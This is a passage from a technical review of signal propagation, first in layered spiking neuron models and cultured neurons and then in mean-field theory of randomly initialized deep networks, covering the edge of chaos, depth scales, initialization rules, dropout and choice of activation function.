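Van Rossum and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They simulated 10 layers of 20 neurons. Each neuron built up a voltage from its inputs, slowly leaked it away, and fired when the voltage reached a threshold. When there was very little background noise, the network behaved like a synfire chain, with strong stimuli producing volleys and weak ones dying out. They then gave every neuron its own background current, averaging 55 picoamperes with random fluctuations of about 70. The neurons now fired about five times a second without any stimulus, and the tenth layer's firing rate followed the stimulus closely.

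Both parts of the current were necessary. The neurons still fired together with only the steady part, while the random part alone prevented this but signals from weak stimuli died out. The random part keeps the neurons at different distances from threshold, so a small input makes a few fire and a larger input makes more fire. The steady part keeps enough of them close to threshold for a weak input to have any effect.

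In these simulations, van Rossum and colleagues also adjusted the synapses so that every layer produced about the same total number of spikes. This kept average activity steady both in the network that carried the signal and in the ones that turned it into volleys, so a branching ratio near 1 could not have distinguished them.

### A network simple enough to calculate

Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown tried to explain why these studies disagreed. They used on-off neurons like Nowotny and Huerta's, with N = 20 neurons in each layer. Each neuron connects to C randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and each connection works with probability p on a given trial. A neuron fires if it receives at least θ inputs. The main quantities are the threshold θ and the connectivity γ = Cp, the average number of working connections per neuron.

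A particular neuron in one layer reaches a particular neuron in the next with probability γ/N. If n neurons fire, the probability that a neuron in the next layer fires is therefore

qₙ = Σ (from k = θ to n) C(n, k) (γ/N)ᵏ (1 − γ/N)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n neurons. When one input is enough to fire a neuron (θ = 1), the formula simplifies, because the neuron stays silent only if all n inputs miss it:

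qₙ = 1 − (1 − γ/N)ⁿ

On average, the next layer then has Nqₙ active neurons. The table gives the results for the three connectivities that Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown illustrate. The fifth-layer figures are approximate because the calculation puts each average into the formula as if it were an exact count.

| Connectivity γ | 5, 10 or 20 active neurons lead in the next layer to | and by the fifth layer to |
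|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.5, 6.4, 10.7 | 1.3, 2.2, 3.2 |
| 1.29 | 5.7, 9.7, 14.7 | 7.3, 9.3, 10.6 |
| 2.55 | 9.9, 14.9, 18.7 | 18.1, 18.3, 18.4 |

Activity dies out at 0.75 and saturates at 2.55, but at 1.29 the fifth layer still shows which input was larger.

Even at 1.29, though, the three counts converge. The branching ratio is close to 1 only when averaged over inputs, since five active neurons become 5.7 while 20 become 14.7. Counts drift toward about 9, and the difference between two counts near that value shrinks by roughly 27% per layer. Only the average activity is steady in this setting, which Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown call neutrally stable.

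### Which patterns of activity persist

Averages also hide chance. At γ = 1.29, ten active neurons lead to 9.7 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2.2, and a single active neuron has a 26% chance of being followed by a silent layer. To keep track of this, Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown follow the whole distribution of spike counts. If n neurons fire in one layer, the probability that m fire in the next is

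Aₙₘ = C(N, m) qₙᵐ (1 − qₙ)ᴺ⁻ᵐ

This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. The count can be anything from 0 to 20, so the entries Aₙₘ form a 21 × 21 matrix. If a row P holds the 21 probabilities for one layer, the next layer's probabilities are PA, and those of the layer after that are PA².

This multiplication rescales each of the matrix's eigenvectors by a factor called its eigenvalue, without changing the eigenvector's shape. Any starting distribution is a sum of eigenvectors. After k layers, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by λᵏ, so only those with eigenvalues near 1 last. One eigenvalue is always exactly 1, and its eigenvector is silence, because a silent layer can't activate the next one. The second-largest eigenvalue therefore determines how long activity lasts, and its eigenvector determines what that activity looks like.

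The calculation can be done by hand for two neurons per layer and θ = 1. At γ = 1, one active neuron leads to zero, one or two active neurons in the next layer with probabilities 25%, 50% and 25%. Two active neurons lead to the same outcomes with probabilities 6%, 38% and 56%. The second eigenvalue is 0.84, so once the initial pattern has faded, activity dies out at each layer in 16% of the trials that were still active. About 17% of trials are still active after ten layers, split almost evenly between those with one active neuron and those with two. At γ = 1.8 the second eigenvalue is 0.9997, so activity almost never dies out from one layer to the next, but both neurons fire in 98% of the active trials, which makes the layer's response nearly all-or-none.

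Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown prove that larger networks behave the same way as the connectivity approaches its maximum. The second eigenvalue approaches 1, and its pattern approaches a mixture of total silence and total firing (assuming that the eigenvectors converge, as their calculations suggest). A useful network needs a second eigenvalue close to 1 without its activity collapsing into that mixture. For 20 neurons and θ = 1, this happens at γ of about 1.3, where the fifth layer's spike counts are also most varied. The smaller eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the details of the input fade, are also near their largest values there. The branching ratio is 1 at almost the same connectivity, so one setting meets both requirements.

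### High thresholds break the match

The simulations and the eigenvalues do not match when a neuron needs many inputs to fire. With θ = 7, the branching ratio in the simulations reaches 1 at γ ≈ 13.75, but the eigenvalues indicate γ ≈ 10.5.

The formula for qₙ with γ = 13.75 predicts that seven active neurons in one layer will activate an average of only 1.5 in the next, and eight will activate 4.6. Ten will activate 12.3, twelve 17.2 and fifteen 19.6. Activity therefore tends to die out when nine or fewer neurons are active and to grow when ten or more are, and within a few layers most trials are silent or saturated. Lowering γ to 10.5 makes the responses more varied, but ten active neurons then activate only 4.3 on average, so weaker signals disappear. For every threshold they tried with excitatory neurons alone, Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown found a connectivity that keeps average activity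 steady. When the threshold is high, the average is steady because trials in which activity explodes offset trials in which it dies out.

Neutral stability of the average is therefore not enough to transmit a signal. Artificial networks started at the edge of chaos have a comparable problem, for different reasons. The disagreement between the earlier studies also makes more sense, because their units had different thresholds. In Beggs and Plenz's simulated networks, where information transmission peaked near a branching ratio of 1, a single input could activate a unit. The models that produced volleys had much higher thresholds, which Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown regard as the key difference. This difference matters for the brain because most real neurons need many inputs to fire.

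They also tested how well an observer could use 25 trials of the output to distinguish two input rates. With θ = 1 and the best connectivity, the observer could distinguish even neighboring rates. With θ = 7, the observer could reliably tell low rates from high ones, but could not tell two high rates or two low rates apart. An all-or-none network therefore transmits only about as much information as a yes-or-no answer.

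### What noise and inhibition change

Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown then added independent random input to every neuron, as van Rossum and colleagues had done. The noise makes the sharp threshold gradual, so a weak signal activates a few neurons instead of none. With θ = 7, noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 inputs and γ = 14.25, five active neurons lead on average to 4.3, ten to 10.2, fifteen to 15.8 and twenty to 18.8. At that connectivity, the branching ratio is 1 and the responses are also varied. The noise also made nearby input rates easier to distinguish than in the noise-free network with θ = 1. However, it makes some neurons fire without a signal, though fewer than 12% do so at the best noise levels.

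Inhibition makes the network easier to tune but, unlike noise, does not restore the transmission of weak signals. Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown made four of the 20 neurons in each layer inhibitory, so that their spikes subtracted from the next layer's input. A given change in activity then changes the net input by only about three quarters as much, and the network tolerates a wider range of connectivities. But with θ = 7, the branching ratio stayed below 1 at every connectivity, so no setting was neutrally stable.

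Tuning matters more in larger networks. Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown measured how far the distribution of spike counts had moved from the input distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With θ = 1 and no noise, the lowest score was 0.33 for 20 neurons per layer but 0.58 for 100, and a narrower range of connectivities worked well in the larger network. Adding the right amount of noise lowered the score for 100 neurons with high thresholds to about 0.32.

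Later simulations also showed that the noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. Hasanzadeh, Rezaei and colleagues (2020), in *Necessary Conditions for Reliable Propagation of Slowly Time-Varying Firing Rate*, optimized the synaptic strengths of feedforward networks and varied their size and noise. Transmission between the first two layers was best with 400 to 500 neurons per layer and noise of 20 to 30 picoamperes. A network in this range carried a slowly changing firing rate through five layers. With too little noise, synchronous volleys built up, and in large networks with too much noise, the rate drifted toward its average and the signal was lost. Van Rossum and colleagues and Litvak and colleagues could therefore both be right about the networks they simulated, since rate transmission is possible only under fairly specific conditions.

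### Layers grown in a dish

None of this shows which conditions hold in real tissue. In *Propagation of temporal and rate signals in cultured multilayer networks*, Barral, Wang and Reyes (2019) grew cortical neurons in narrow compartments 0.4 millimeters apart and let them connect across the gaps. They used light to stimulate 20 to 40 neurons in the first layer and recorded from four successive layers.

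In sparse cultures, the light triggered a synchronous response that faded until almost no neuron fired in the fourth layer. In dense cultures the initial burst also disappeared, but the firing that followed it often lasted several hundred milliseconds and reliably reached the fourth layer. The rate of this later firing also carried information about the stimulus. When the light pulses were more spread out in time, neurons in the first layer fired less, and the difference was still present in the fourth. The spread of the neurons' first spikes grew from layer to layer, whereas firing had become more synchronous in Reyes's earlier experiment.

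Unlike the feedforward networks of the theory, these cultures also had connections within each layer and back to the previous one. Barral and colleagues attribute the lasting activity to these recurrent connections and to NMDA receptors, whose effects on a neuron outlast the incoming spike. The experiment shows that layers of living neurons can carry a firing rate, but not whether they could do so with forward connections and noise alone. Transmission was also slow, with the first spikes arriving about 36 milliseconds later in each successive layer, compared with 9 in the sparse cultures. At 36 milliseconds per layer, a signal would cross only about four layers in the 150 milliseconds that people need to categorize a scene.

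## How does a signal change with depth in a random artificial network?

Cayco Gajic and Shea-Brown had to follow a whole distribution of spike counts because chance matters a great deal in a layer of 20 neurons. Artificial layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so chance largely averages out. The size of a signal and the similarity between two signals at each layer then describe a random network quite well. Mean-field theory calculates both by replacing averages over a layer's neurons with expected values, which is exact for infinitely wide layers. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked out the theory for signals traveling forward in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) extended it to gradients in *Deep Information Propagation*.

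In both papers, each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σw²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer. Each bias is drawn from a Gaussian with variance σb². Dividing by N keeps the input to a neuron about the same size regardless of how many neurons feed into it. For a given activation function, the initialization has only two settings, σw² and σb².

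### The size of a signal

Let qₗ be the mean squared input to the neurons of layer l. Each neuron's input is a bias plus a sum of N products, each a weight times the output of one neuron in the previous layer. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the variances of the products add up. Each product contributes σw²/N times the sending neuron's squared output, so all N contribute σw² times the previous layer's mean squared output, and the bias adds σb².

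A sum of many small independent terms is close to Gaussian, so the inputs to the sending neurons are Gaussian too, with variance qₗ₋₁. We can therefore replace the average over neurons with an expected value E over a standard Gaussian variable z:

qₗ = σw² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ z)²] + σb²

The right-hand side depends on the signal only through its size in the previous layer, so repeating this calculation gives the size at every depth.

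In a tanh network with σw² = 1.76 and σb² = 0.05, a layer with q = 0.80 has an expected squared output of 0.354, so q in the next layer is 1.76 × 0.354 + 0.05 = 0.67. In the layers after that, q is 0.62, 0.59 and 0.58. A weak signal with q = 0.10 grows to 0.20, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.47. Both signals approach the steady value q* = 0.57, which the formula maps to itself. This steady value exists because tanh limits large signals and the biases stop small ones from dying out. Poole and colleagues found that signals often settle within four layers, and their simulated networks of 1,000 neurons per layer followed the predicted curve closely.

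Once q has settled, it no longer depends on the input. A faint picture and a bright one produce equally strong activity in the deep layers, so any information that remains about the input must be in the pattern of activity.

### The similarity of two signals

Now feed two inputs to the same network. When both have reached size q*, we can measure their similarity by the correlation c, which is the average over neurons of the product of the two inputs to each neuron, divided by q*. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The reasoning that gave the size of a signal also gives the correlation:

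cₗ = (σw² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σb²) / q*

Here u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation cₗ₋₁. If the correlation is 1, u₁ equals u₂ and the formula gives 1 again, so identical signals stay identical.

For nearly identical signals, let ε = 1 − c. The mean squared difference between the two signals is 2q*ε, so ε works as a squared distance. The biases cancel when we subtract one signal from the other, because both pass through the same neurons. The difference in a neuron's output is roughly the slope of the activation function times the difference in its input. Squaring, averaging and multiplying by σw² gives

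εₗ ≈ χ1 εₗ₋₁, with χ1 = σw² E[φ'(√q* z)²]

Poole and colleagues obtain the growth factor, χ1, both as the slope of the correlation formula at c = 1 and as the average amount by which one layer's Jacobian multiplies the squared length of a small random disturbance. The Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of χ1, since χ1 applies to squared distances. A network is ordered if χ1 is below 1 and chaotic if it is above 1. The edge-of-chaos condition, χ1 = 1, goes back to a 1988 theory of chaos in recurrent networks.

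### The phase diagram for tanh

The bias variance does not appear in the formula for χ1, but it affects χ1 through q*. Larger biases push more neurons onto the flat parts of the tanh curve, which lowers the average slope, so the network needs larger weights to reach the edge of chaos. The edge is at σw² = 1 without biases and at σw² = 1.76 when σb² = 0.05. The table shows values calculated from the formulas for three weight variances at σb² = 0.05.

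| σw² | Steady signal q* | Growth factor χ1 | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.76 | ordered |
| 1.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | edge of chaos |
| 2.50 | 1.06 | 1.13 | chaotic |

On a chart with σw² on one axis and σb² on the other, the edge of chaos is therefore a curve that starts at σw² = 1 and bends toward larger weights. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, give a simple way to calculate it. On the edge, σw² must equal 1/E[φ'(√q z)²]. Substituting this into the equation for the steady signal leaves only q unknown:

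q = σb² + E[φ(√q z)²] / E[φ'(√q z)²]

One picks σb², starts at q = 0 and evaluates the right-hand side repeatedly until q stops changing.

In the ordered phase, every input ends up producing the same pattern of activity. Hayou and colleagues illustrate this with random networks of 20 layers and 300 neurons per layer, whose outputs were almost the same for every input.

In the chaotic phase, correlations also settle at a fixed value c*, but it is below 1. Poole and colleagues explain that biases make signals more alike, while large weights and the curved activation function make them less alike. With moderately large weights, the two effects balance at an intermediate correlation, and with very large weights c* falls to 0. Because c* does not depend on the inputs, two photographs of the same cat end up as similar as two photographs of unrelated things. A deep chaotic network therefore loses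 the information about which inputs resembled each other, as an ordered one does.

Poole and colleagues nevertheless saw an advantage in chaos. They fed a circle of inputs into random networks and tracked the resulting curve from layer to layer. In the chaotic phase, the curve's length grows by a factor of √χ1 per layer, or about 500-fold over 100 layers at χ1 = 1.13, and the curve becomes more tangled. A network with a single hidden layer can lengthen a curve only in proportion to its number of neurons, so it would need exponentially many to match a deep one. Depth therefore lets even random networks compute very complicated functions, but this result does not show that training can find useful ones. The same stretching also pushes apart a network's responses to a picture and to a slightly noisy copy of it.

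### How many layers information survives

In the ordered phase, a fraction χ1ˡ of the difference between two signals is left after l layers, which we can write as e^(−l/ξc) with

ξc = −1 / ln χ1

The depth scale for correlation, −1/ln χ1, is the number of layers over which ε falls by a factor of e. It is 9.5 layers at χ1 = 0.9, about 100 at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. For the ordered network in the table, it is 3.6 layers. As χ1 approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0 and the depth scale grows without limit.

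The chaotic phase has a finite depth scale too. There the distance that fades is the one between the current correlation and c*. Its factor per layer is σw² E[φ'(u₁)φ'(u₂)], calculated at correlation c*, and this factor is below 1. The depth scale is therefore short far from the edge on either side and long near it. Schoenholz and colleagues checked this by starting from a correlation of 0.6 and applying the formulas layer by layer for many weight variances between 0.1 and 3. The depth scales they measured agreed well with the predicted ones. (They also showed that dropout, a technique that randomly silences neurons during training, removes the edge altogether.)

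The size of a signal has its own depth scale, ξq, which stays short even at the edge. A small deviation from q* shrinks at each layer by the factor

χ1 + σw² E[φ''(√q* z) φ(√q* z)]

For tanh, the second term is always negative because the curve flattens away from zero. At the edge of chaos with σb² = 0.05, the factor is 0.52 and ξq is about 1.5 layers. So a critical tanh network loses information about the strength of its input almost at once, but retains information about the similarity between inputs far longer.

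### Why gradients obey the same factor

During backpropagation, each neuron receives an error signal δ, which is how much the loss would change if the neuron's input changed slightly. Neuron i collects the error signals of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the sum by its own slope:

δᵢ = φ'(hᵢ) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ δⱼ

To find the mean squared error signal, we square both sides and average. The squared slope averages to E[φ'(√q* z)²]. In a network of constant width, the sum has N terms, each with weight variance σw²/N, so it contributes σw² times the mean squared error signal of the layer above. The product is that signal multiplied by χ1, which is also the factor in the forward direction.

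Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Over 100 layers, the mean square of the error signal falls to about 10⁻¹² of its initial value in the first network of the table and grows more than 200,000-fold in the third. The typical size of the signal reaching the early layers is a millionth of the original in the first network and about 500 times the original in the third.

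Schoenholz and colleagues tested the prediction on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using images of handwritten digits. The squared gradient changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, at about the predicted rate. The measurements differed from the theory mainly near the critical point, and the researchers attributed the difference to the networks' limited width.

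The same team also compared the gradients that two different inputs produce. The covariance of these gradients, which measures how far they agree, decays over the depth scale ξc in both phases. Rescaling the exploding gradients of a chaotic network would therefore not be enough to make it learn well, because the early layers would receive large corrections that were unrelated to each other even for similar images.

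The calculation treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. Researchers call this the gradient independence assumption. An error signal δⱼ depends on the input to neuron j, which depends on the weights Wⱼᵢ that multiply δⱼ in the sum. Each weight has a tiny effect on that input, but the effects of N weights could add up.

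Yang's *Tensor Programs II* (2020) notes that calculations based on the assumption still agree with simulations of wide networks. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) then proved that the assumption gives the right answer for the neural tangent kernel, a quantity that describes how a very wide network learns, provided that the network passes a simple check. Roughly, the output layer's weights must be random and independent of everything below them. According to *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the result also makes the calculation of gradient covariance exact at infinite width. The proof covers networks at initialization, when the weights are still random, which is sufficient for the argument about vanishing and exploding gradients.

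### ReLU and the standard initialization rules

With ReLU, the integrals are easy enough to do by hand. Half of the Gaussian inputs are negative and give zero, and the other half pass through unchanged. The mean squared output is therefore q/2. The squared slope is 0 for half of the neurons and 1 for the rest, so its mean is 1/2:

qₗ = (σw²/2) qₗ₋₁ + σb², and χ1 = σw²/2

For ReLU, χ1 equals 1 when σw² = 2. At that value each layer adds σb² to the signal, so the signal grows without limit unless σb is 0. ReLU therefore has a single critical point, at σw² = 2 and σb = 0, whereas tanh has a curve of them. At ReLU's critical point every signal keeps its original size, so signals don't converge to a common steady value q*.

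ReLU also has no chaotic phase like that of tanh. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles every output and leaves the angles between signals unchanged. When σw² is above 2, two signals and the distance between them grow, but their correlation changes exactly as it would at the critical point. This is one reason Schoenholz and colleagues say their framework does not cover ReLU.

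The common initialization rules predate this theory, but they correspond to points on its chart. A rule associated with Yann LeCun gives each weight a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of neurons feeding the layer. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a variance of 2/(n + m), where m is the number of neurons in the layer, as a compromise between keeping the forward signal stable and keeping the gradient stable. When n = m, both rules give σw² = 1. This is exactly right for tanh without biases, because tanh is close to a straight line with slope 1 for small inputs.

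With ReLU, however, σw² = 1 gives χ1 = 1/2, so the mean squared signal halves at each layer and after 30 layers is down to about a billionth of its original value. He, Zhang and colleagues therefore doubled the weight variance to 2/n in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which is the critical point for ReLU. They derived it from the size of the signals alone, without considering the similarity between inputs. For ReLU variants that multiply negative inputs by a slope a instead of replacing them with zero, they give σw² = 2/(1 + a²). When a = 1, the variant is linear and the formula gives σw² = 1, as in the older rules.

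In their experiments, a 22-layer ReLU network learned under either rule, though its error began to fall earlier under the new one. A 30-layer network learned only under the new rule. They also explained why networks with more than about eight layers had often failed to learn when researchers gave all weights a standard deviation of 0.01. In one well-known network with ten convolutional layers (which apply the same weights across an image), the right standard deviations were between 0.021 and 0.059. Using 0.01 throughout shrank the gradient by a factor of about 17,000 between the tenth layer and the second.

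When widths vary, keeping the size of the forward signal steady requires a weight variance of 2/n, while keeping the gradient steady requires 2/m. He and colleagues show that either choice is sufficient. With 2/m, the forward signal changes over the whole network only by the ratio of an early layer's width to a late layer's, because the factors in between cancel.

Software defaults do not always follow these rules. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, place the default initialization of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, in the ordered phase. This default corresponds to σw² = 1/3. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so χ1 is at most 1/3 and the depth scale is less than one layer. For ReLU, χ1 is 1/6. This hardly matters in a network with three layers, but a plain 50-layer network that keeps the default will begin training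 with almost no signal reaching its last layer.

### Similarity still fades at the edge of chaos

At the edge of chaos, χ1 = 1, so very small differences between signals keep their size. Larger differences shrink because activation functions are curved. When two signals have correlation c, the next layer multiplies a small change in c by σw² E[φ'(u₁)φ'(u₂)], where u₁ and u₂ are the inputs that a neuron receives from the two signals. If the signals are identical, the slopes φ'(u₁) and φ'(u₂) are equal and the factor is χ1, which is 1. If the signals differ, the slopes differ too, and the factor falls below 1 because the average product of two unequal quantities with the same distribution is smaller than the average of their squares. The factor stays at 1 only for a straight-line activation function, which has the same slope everywhere.

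For a smooth activation function, the loss per layer is approximately

εₗ = εₗ₋₁ − κ εₗ₋₁², with κ = ½ q* σw² E[φ''(√q* z)²]

The second derivative φ'' measures the curvature. Taking the reciprocal of both sides shows that 1/ε increases by about κ at each layer. After ℓ layers, a starting difference of ε has therefore become

ε / (1 + κεℓ)

With κ = 0.02, a starting difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25 after 100 layers and 0.045 after 1,000. A starting difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.083 and then 0.033. The larger difference shrinks faster, and both eventually approach 1/(κℓ), whatever their starting values. Like Gross's disturbance at the balance point, these differences fade slowly, far more slowly than the exponential loss elsewhere. At great depth, however, this still erases the distinction between pairs of inputs that were very similar and pairs that were only somewhat similar.

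How quickly this happens depends on the position along the critical curve. Hayou and colleagues calculate that 1/κ is about 50 for a tanh network with σb = 0.05 (σb² = 0.0025), so κ is about 0.02, the value used above. At σb² = 0.05, the value in the table, κ is about 0.16, and after 100 layers starting differences of 0.5 and 0.1 shrink to about 0.06 and 0.04. Smaller biases preserve these differences better, but they also reduce q*, until the signal is tiny. The proposed compromise is to choose σb so that 1/κ is about equal to the number of layers.

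ReLU compresses differences faster. Its sharp corner at zero makes the formula with κ inapplicable, but at the critical point Hayou and colleagues found an exact rule for the correlation:

cₗ = cₗ₋₁/2 + (cₗ₋₁ arcsin cₗ₋₁ + √(1 − cₗ₋₁²)) / π

Two uncorrelated inputs (c = 0) reach a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. At large depth ℓ, the remaining difference, 1 − c, falls as 9π²/(2ℓ²), so about 0.004 is left after 100 layers. In a tanh network with κ = 0.02, about 0.33 is left at the same depth.

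*Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) describes what this does to individual neurons under He's rule. The mean squared input to a neuron stays the same from layer to layer, as intended, but a growing share of it comes from a component that is common to all examples. Most neurons in a deep layer receive a large positive or large negative input that barely changes from one example to the next.

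### Where the critical curve ends

Since κ shrinks with q*, the least compression should occur where the critical curve of tanh begins, at σb = 0 and σw = 1. The steady signal there is zero, but Combette and colleagues point out that the signal approaches zero slowly, as 1/(2ℓ) for tanh, so q is still about 0.005 after 100 layers. The average product of two signals fades at the same rate as their sizes, so their correlation, the ratio of the two, settles at a value that still depends on the original inputs.

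This works only if the activation function has no curvature at zero, as with tanh and sine. For the other functions tested or analyzed, similarity collapses. Gradients also weaken at this point, but slowly. For tanh, the mean square of the error signal falls roughly as 1/ℓ, so after 100 layers it is about 1% of its original value, and the signal's typical size is about 10% of its original value.

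With even smaller weights and no biases, the correlation would in principle also survive, because signals and their products again shrink at the same rate. But they shrink exponentially, and after a few dozen layers they become too small for a computer to represent accurately. Combette and colleagues conclude that σb = 0 and σw = 1 (or the equivalent for other functions) is the only practical setting that preserves similarity to unlimited depth in a plain network.

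All of this assumes infinitely wide layers. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021) drop that assumption in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, using methods from field theory, a branch of physics. They write the distribution of the inputs to a layer's neurons as a Gaussian plus corrections in powers of 1/N. The leading term gives the same formula for q as above. The first correction describes how the neurons within a layer depend on one another. Each layer adds to the corrections from the layer before, so they build up with depth.

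## Do networks started at the edge of chaos train better?

Plain deep networks train much better when they start near the edge of chaos, and deeper networks have to start closer to it. Plain networks have no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network. However, some points on the edge work much better than others, and a network that learns its training data may still fail on new data.

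### The training grid

Schoenholz and colleagues reasoned that a random network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the last layer and information about its errors reaches the first. Similarity between signals fades over the depth scale ξc, so a trainable network should not be much deeper than ξc. To test this, they trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, weight variances σw² from 1 to 4, and a bias variance σb² of 0.05. The edge of chaos for that bias variance is at σw² = 1.76, so the networks covered both the ordered and chaotic phases.

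The networks classified images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories). Schoenholz and colleagues used two training methods. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and RMSProp also adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. They trained for between 200 and 14,000 steps, depending on the comparison, and found that networks learned when their depth L satisfied

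L ≲ 6ξc

By this rule, a network with σw² = 1 can be trained with up to about 20 layers, and one with σw² = 1.5 with up to about 90. A 300-layer network needs a depth scale of at least 50 layers, which requires a growth factor χ1 within about 0.02 of 1. The depth limit did not noticeably depend on the dataset, the training method or the number of steps. Networks closer to the edge of chaos also learned faster.

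The factor of six came from the data, not the theory. Over six depth scales, the difference ε = 1 − c between two signals shrinks by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Schoenholz and colleagues did not know why networks can tolerate that much loss but no more.

The networks that trained reached 100% accuracy on their training images, but on new images they got 98% on MNIST and only 55% on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks with skip connections already exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 at the time. Schoenholz and colleagues said they aimed to show which networks could train, not to get the best test accuracy.

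### Why dropout limits depth

Dropout silences a random share of the neurons for each training example and scales up the rest to compensate. Suppose the same image passes through a network twice. Without dropout, the two signals are identical in every layer. With dropout, a different set of neurons is missing each time, so the signals drift apart. If each neuron survives with probability ρ, two identical signals have a correlation of 1 − h one layer later, where

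h = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) σw² E[φ(√q* z)²] / q*

In the tanh network on the edge at σb² = 0.05, silencing 1% of the neurons gives h ≈ 0.009. Each layer adds h to ε, while the curvature of the activation function removes κε², with κ ≈ 0.16. The two balance at ε = √(h/κ) ≈ 0.24, and ε drifts toward this value for every pair of images, identical or unrelated. Near it, each layer multiplies a deviation by about 1 − 2√(κh), which gives a depth scale of about 13 layers. Six depth scales are just under 80 layers.

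Schoenholz and colleagues repeated their MNIST grid with dropout silencing 1%, 2% or 6% of the neurons. Even 1% limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, close to this estimate. The experiment also separates two explanations for the limit, unstable gradients and fading similarity between signals. For a single input, dropout acts like a larger weight variance, so a suitable σw² still keeps the size of the gradient steady. Only the similarity between signals fades, and ξc correctly predicted which networks trained, so stable gradients were not enough for training.

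The theory also predicted that the agreement between two images' gradients would fade faster than the gradients themselves. In *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019) simulated random 200-layer networks and found that both changed at the same rate. If they are right, the limit on depth comes from the signals traveling forward. They also report a formula that describes trainable depth more precisely than the original rule.

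Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, worked out how the depth scale on the edge depends on the amount of dropout, h. For smooth functions such as tanh, it grows as h^(−1/2), so it doubles when dropout falls to a quarter. For functions with a corner, such as ReLU, it grows as h^(−1/3), so doubling it requires dropout to fall to an eighth. ReLU's depth scale is also lower to begin with, only about 6 layers at 1% dropout according to the same theory. Under the six-depth-scale rule, a 1,000-layer tanh network at σb² = 0.05 would be trainable only if dropout silenced no more than about one neuron in 16,000.

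The theory also predicts that a fixed total amount of dropout preserves more information when it is concentrated in a few layers than when it is spread evenly. For tanh networks, doubling the dropout rate in half of the layers and using none in the rest lengthens the average depth scale by about 40%. In the theory, it does not matter which half is chosen, but Fernandez Sarmiento argues for the layers nearest the input, because a disturbance there affects more of the network.

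In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three dropout layers from the input end to the output end raised the loss on test images from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 39.5%. Under the theory of fading signals, the block's position makes no difference, so this result supports the separate argument about disturbance. Much of the benefit of early dropout came late in training, when the networks were overfitting. At the point of lowest test loss, the CIFAR networks with early dropout had a loss only 1.4% to 2.5% lower than those with evenly spread dropout.

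Dropout can also block a signal by silencing every neuron in a layer. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) shows that the chance of this approaches zero as depth increases, if the width grows faster than the logarithm of the depth. With 50% dropout and 10 neurons per layer, a 1,000-layer network has about a 62% chance of having at least one silent layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the chance is practically zero, so silent layers cannot explain the limit near 100 layers in wide networks with 1% dropout.

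### The activation function

At the edge of chaos, similarity fades more slowly with smooth activation functions than with ReLU, so smooth functions should train better in very deep networks. Hayou and colleagues tested this with networks of 200 layers and 300 neurons per layer, each started at the edge for its activation function. One of the functions was ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that replaces a negative input x with eˣ − 1. The table gives accuracy on test images after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data).

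| Activation function | MNIST, 10 epochs | MNIST, 100 epochs | CIFAR-10, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8% | 93.6% | 36.6% |
| tanh | 89.8% | 97.2% | 44.1% |
| ELU | 96.1% | 97.6% | 46% or 48% (the paper gives both) |

As predicted, the smooth functions did better throughout, and the gap was widest early in training. When started in the ordered phase, the same networks scored about 10%, the level of random guessing. That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Hayou and colleagues set both σw and σb to 1, far from the edge. For ReLU, this gives a depth scale of 1.4 layers, so the network was about 140 depth scales deep.

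They also tested their rule for matching σb to the number of layers. For 30 tanh layers, the rule gave σb = 0.071 and a search found 0.080. For 200 layers, the rule gave 0.022 and the search found 0.020, but that was the smallest value tried, so the optimum may be lower.

### Some points on the edge are better than others

As σw² and σb² increase along the edge of chaos, the steady signal q* grows and more tanh neurons saturate, meaning that their outputs sit near −1 or 1. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, asked where this starts to impede training. They reasoned that neurons can represent most when their outputs are spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. The distance from a perfectly even spread, measured as a relative entropy, is

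S = ½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2

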